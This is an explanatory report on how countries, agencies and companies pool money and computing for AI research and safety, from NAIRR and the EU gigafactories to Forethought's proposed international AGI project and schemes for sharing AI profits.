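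University researchers often can't afford the chips they need to study advanced AI. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) started in January 2024 as a pilot that gives them computing time, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, leads the pilot. CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center* reports that 14 federal agencies and 28 private partners back NAIRR. The partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to GovExec (2026). Only researchers and educators in the United States can use NAIRR.

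The pilot has supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. It was due to end in January 2026 but is now becoming permanent. In September NSF announced an operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run the programme's website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply computing. NJIT's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists a single award of $35 million for this work. Agencies and companies still have to supply the computing, so researchers who want to examine AI companies critically may depend partly on what those companies donate.

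### Europe's factories and gigafactories

The European Union has a network of 19 "AI factories" that are attached to its supercomputers and offer free support to start-ups and smaller companies. Some are running and others are still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

The EU also wants up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would be about four times as powerful as the largest data centre in the EU today. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion, and private investors another €20 billion.

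The public money works as an advance order for computing time. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, will choose the winning bids and, together with 18 member states, buy computing time from the winners. A large signed order should make it easier for a builder to borrow the rest of the money it needs. Industry will lead the sites, but public and private users in all participating countries can apply for time on them, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026).

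No gigafactory exists yet. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline for the larger sites moved to 3 December. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible, called the delay "very regrettable" and said member states had asked for time to arrange money and contracts, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). The deadline for the category in which Spain is bidding has since moved again, to 30 December, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. If EuroHPC picks the winners early in 2027 and the planned 18-month schedule holds, the first sites will open in the second half of 2028.

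Countries and companies were keen at first. Virkkunen had expected four or five proposals and received 77. But Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, relaying another outlet's unnamed sources, says that some companies now doubt the business model. Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion share is available, and the rest depends on a budget that politicians have not yet agreed. The sites must also split their capacity equally between training models and running them, but experts estimate that about 30% of demand is for training and 70% for running. If demand followed that pattern, a site that sold all of the half reserved for running models would still have more than a quarter of its total capacity idle.

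The evidence about demand is second-hand, but Stan also reports that governments have committed only about €1 billion. The chips will come from American companies, so the gigafactories would make Europe less dependent on American data centres but not on American hardware.

### What middle powers could do together

Nicolas Miailhe, who co-founded the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, wants countries outside the United States and China to share research institutions, computing budgets and experts. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, he estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, which leaves 5% for everyone else. Even if every country outside the United States and China joined the pool, it would have only two thirds of China's capacity and less than a seventh of America's.

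Such a pool could hardly win a race to AGI, but testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. Miailhe argues more convincingly that shared expertise would give these countries a stronger claim to take part in verification. The United States and China could still refuse to let them examine unreleased models.

### Shared money for safety research

The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. Its backers include the Canadian and Australian governments, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies. The institute also lists Anthropic as a backer. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million available, about a fifth, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 the fund announced its first grants, to 60 projects in eight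 countries. Researchers from any discipline can receive up to £1 million, and the average grant is about £450,000. The projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their results.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a smaller AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers to study risks and ways of testing models. The fund started in 2023 with a little over $10 million from the companies and several philanthropies. The Forum oversees research into its own members' products, whereas a public institute runs the Alignment Project, which also takes their money.

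The international network of AI safety institutes pools expertise more than money, since each government pays for its own institute. According to Miailhe, the members include Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, and Britain now manages the network. Members can compare test methods, but they can't make a company submit to a test abroad. China is not a member, so it would not automatically accept a method the members agreed on.

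Current AI was instead set up to fund AI that serves the public, such as open data and tools that commercial developers neglect. Governments, foundations and companies launched it at the Paris summit in February 2025 with pledges of $400 million, 16% of the $2.5 billion it hoped to raise over five years. People can use such open tools even if their country didn't help pay for them.

### How the pools compare with private spending

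Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. That averages about $83 million for every hour of the year. The table uses exchange rates of $1.35 to the pound and $1.15 to the euro.

| Pool | Amount | How long the four companies take to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund at launch | $10 million | 7 minutes |
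| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 25 minutes |
| Alignment Project | £27 million ($36 million) | 26 minutes |
| Current AI at launch | $400 million | 5 hours |
| Gigafactories, EU money available now | €1 billion ($1.15 billion) | 14 hours |
| Gigafactories, all planned money | €30 billion ($34.5 billion) | 17 days |

Even if Europe raised all the money for its gigafactories, the pools in the table would total only about 5% of what the four companies planned to invest in one year, and the European money would arrive over several years.

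The comparison gives a fair idea of who can afford to build the most capable models, but it is a poor way to judge whether safety research gets enough money. The $725 billion pays for data centres that also serve ordinary cloud customers, and it leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams. Some safety research is also cheap. A £450,000 grant can employ a few people for a year or two, though they may still need a company's permission to study its best model.

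### Two proposals for international institutions

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, describe two organisations that would pool much more. Neither exists.

The first, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would buy or develop advanced AI and make it available to countries that commercial developers serve badly. For example, a company may see little profit in a model that works well in a language spoken by poor farmers. Member states and development programmes would fund the collaborative. The proposal follows the example of Gavi, an alliance that negotiates bulk vaccine purchases for poor countries.

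Ho and colleagues doubt that access to AI alone would help much where people lack electricity, education or internet connections. More speculatively, they suggest offering access as a reward for accepting rules on AI. But an AI system attractive enough to change a government's behaviour may also be powerful enough to be dangerous if misused. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude states likely to use AI for war, including some of those it is most important to restrain.

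The second, an AI Safety Project, would bring together leading researchers and give them plenty of computing power and access to companies' models. It would follow the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment. Ho and colleagues expect governments and developers worried about AI's risks to start it and other countries to join later.

They see two main difficulties. The project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can influence new models directly, though researchers could hold posts in both places. Companies might also refuse access to their models for fear that someone would copy them. Some work avoids this problem, because researchers can develop many tests by sending a model questions over the internet. Those who study a model's inner workings need its weights, but an older model's may be good enough.

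People use "CERN for AI" to mean either a shared safety laboratory or a shared effort to build the most capable systems. The second raises much harder questions, because such systems could give their owners a product to sell or a military advantage, which discoveries in particle physics usually don't.

### Intelsat as a model for building AGI together

Forethought prefers a commercial precedent. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines the organisation that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries set up in 1964 to own a global satellite network. Members invested capital and paid to use the satellites. In exchange, they got service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Private companies competed to build the equipment.

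Votes depended on how much each country used the system, initially estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1%, but important decisions also required 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so the Americans needed some European support. If members couldn't agree on a budget, contract or launch within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans couldn't block a decision indefinitely. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

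Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent by 1969. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American share of the vote at 40%. Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of an important technology, and that a small group of allies can set up an organisation quickly.

Intelsat is weaker evidence about AGI. Everyone expected America's lead in satellites to shrink, so its allies could accept poor terms at first and negotiate better ones later. If AGI makes its owner stronger every year, the allies would have less bargaining power when they renegotiated. Forethought notes that they do have one advantage they lacked with satellites, because the United States depends on companies in Taiwan and the Netherlands for advanced chips and the machines that make them.

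Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a tentative note, develops the model into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to ownership, unlike at Intelsat. The United States would own 52%, the other founders would own 15% between them, and later members could buy another 23%. The remaining 10% would go to all countries that agree to stop training the most advanced models. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. The most important decisions, such as which goals to give the AGI, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

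The first of these checks may be weak, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would have about 68% of the votes, enough to reach two thirds by itself. The only remaining check would be the need for six founders' consent.

The project would also be expensive. Forethought thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the eight other than the United States would together owe $150 billion for one such run, or nearly $19 billion each on average. All EU governments together plan to spend about €10 billion on the gigafactories and are struggling to find the money.

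### The case for a single project and the objections

Forethought's main argument is that a project with no competitors would be free to be careful. It could pause for several months at a dangerous moment without anyone overtaking it, and avoid building the riskiest applications. Compared with a purely American project, a shared one would also make it harder for one government to use AGI to rule the others.

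A joint project has this advantage only if it replaces its competitors. If American and Chinese developers keep working on their own, the project adds another team to the race, which usually makes a disaster more likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Forethought would therefore require members to ban all frontier training outside the project.

But Forethought also suggests that allies could pressure the United States into joining a shared project by threatening to build their own "Airbus for AGI", or even to cut corners and race faster. If the threat failed, they might have to carry it out, which would add another reckless competitor to the race.

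A second objection is that sharing a project spreads dangerous knowledge. A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that stopping the technology from spreading would be hard, perhaps impossible, and that this alone might make the project undesirable. Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and dividing them among the founders, so that using them would require six of the nine to agree. A thief who broke into one government's store would get nothing useful. But the project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so thieves could attack its data centres instead. Encryption also doesn't stop researchers from taking what they know to another employer.

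The third objection is that a monopoly on AGI would concentrate power. How serious this is depends on the alternative, since a joint project would spread control more widely than an American government project but perhaps less widely than several regulated private companies. As an extra safeguard, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that can shut down the data centres. If any country could use them alone, it could stop an American takeover, but it could also threaten a shutdown to get better terms.

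Forethought tentatively considers a joint project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and poor decisions. The argument for the project is strongest if the United States would otherwise build AGI alone. It is weak if regulated companies could manage the transition safely, because the project would then create an unnecessary monopoly.

### Sharing the gains

Sharing the profits doesn't require joint development. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, explains why profits might matter more after AGI. He describes the economy's output as

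*Y* = *A F*(*K*, *L* + *M*)

where *A* is technology, *K* is ordinary capital, *L* is human labour and *M* is AI computing and robots. Labour and machines are added together because, in this model, machines can do any work that people can. If a machine can do an hour's work for $5, no employer has reason to pay a person more than $5. Income then goes mainly to those who own machines. Korinek assumes that capable robots follow soon after AGI, so the model describes an extreme case.

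A government can tax the owners in its own country and support workers there, but it has little reason to send the money abroad. A windfall clause is one way to reach people elsewhere. A company promises in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. Suppose it promises nothing from the first $100 billion of annual profit, 1% of profit between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and 20% of anything above that. On a profit of $2 trillion it would owe:

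- 1% of $900 billion, which is $9 billion
- 20% of $1 trillion, which is $200 billion

The total of $209 billion is about 10% of the profit, or $26 for each of 8 billion people. On a profit of $300 billion, the company would owe only $2 billion, or 25 cents per person.

Such a promise costs a company little, because most companies will never earn that much, and a company pays nothing while it is still competing. The promise may be hard to enforce when payment is due, because the company would then be richer than many governments. The company could also avoid most of the payment without openly breaking its word. If it spent an additional $1 trillion on research, its profit would fall from $2 trillion to $1 trillion and its payment from $209 billion to $9 billion.

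A public wealth fund instead owns shares on behalf of citizens and can pay them dividends, as Alaska does with a fund built from oil revenue. If an American fund owned 5% of the same company, and the company paid out half its $2 trillion profit, the fund would receive $50 billion, or about $147 for each of 340 million Americans. The fund could also receive some income when profits were lower. But someone has to buy the shares or make companies hand them over, and people in other countries get nothing.

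The 10% that Forethought sets aside would work like an international wealth fund. Half would be divided equally among countries and half by population. Suppose the project paid $1 trillion in dividends, so that the fund had $100 billion to share among 190 countries with 8 billion people. Each country would get about $263 million plus $6.25 per person. That comes to $269 per person in a country of one million people, but less than $9 per person in a country of 100 million. Small countries would have a good reason to support the project, though few of them could build AGI anyway.

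### Which schemes need rivals

Computing pools, research funds and public wealth funds work among friendly countries, or even within one country. The Alignment Project's results can help Chinese developers whether or not the Chinese government contributes. A company can adopt a windfall clause alone, but the clause pays out only if that company earns the windfall. If three companies were equally likely to earn it and only one had signed, the public would have a two-thirds chance of getting nothing.

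A network of safety institutes can improve its members' tests without China, but those tests can reassure both sides only if China takes part. A joint AGI project depends on its rivals even more, because it can slow down safely only if they have stopped or are far behind.

Forethought doesn't expect the United States to accept China as a founder, but its proposal would let China join later and buy shares. If China stayed outside but stopped training its most advanced models, it would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, permission to trade in AI products, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would also get about 0.9% of the project from the reserved shares. In Tan's example, the race stopped causing premature deployment only once the runner-up got about 47% of the prize. China might accept far less than that if it believed that it was losing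 or that the race would probably end in disaster, but a government that thought it could win would have little reason to take the offer.
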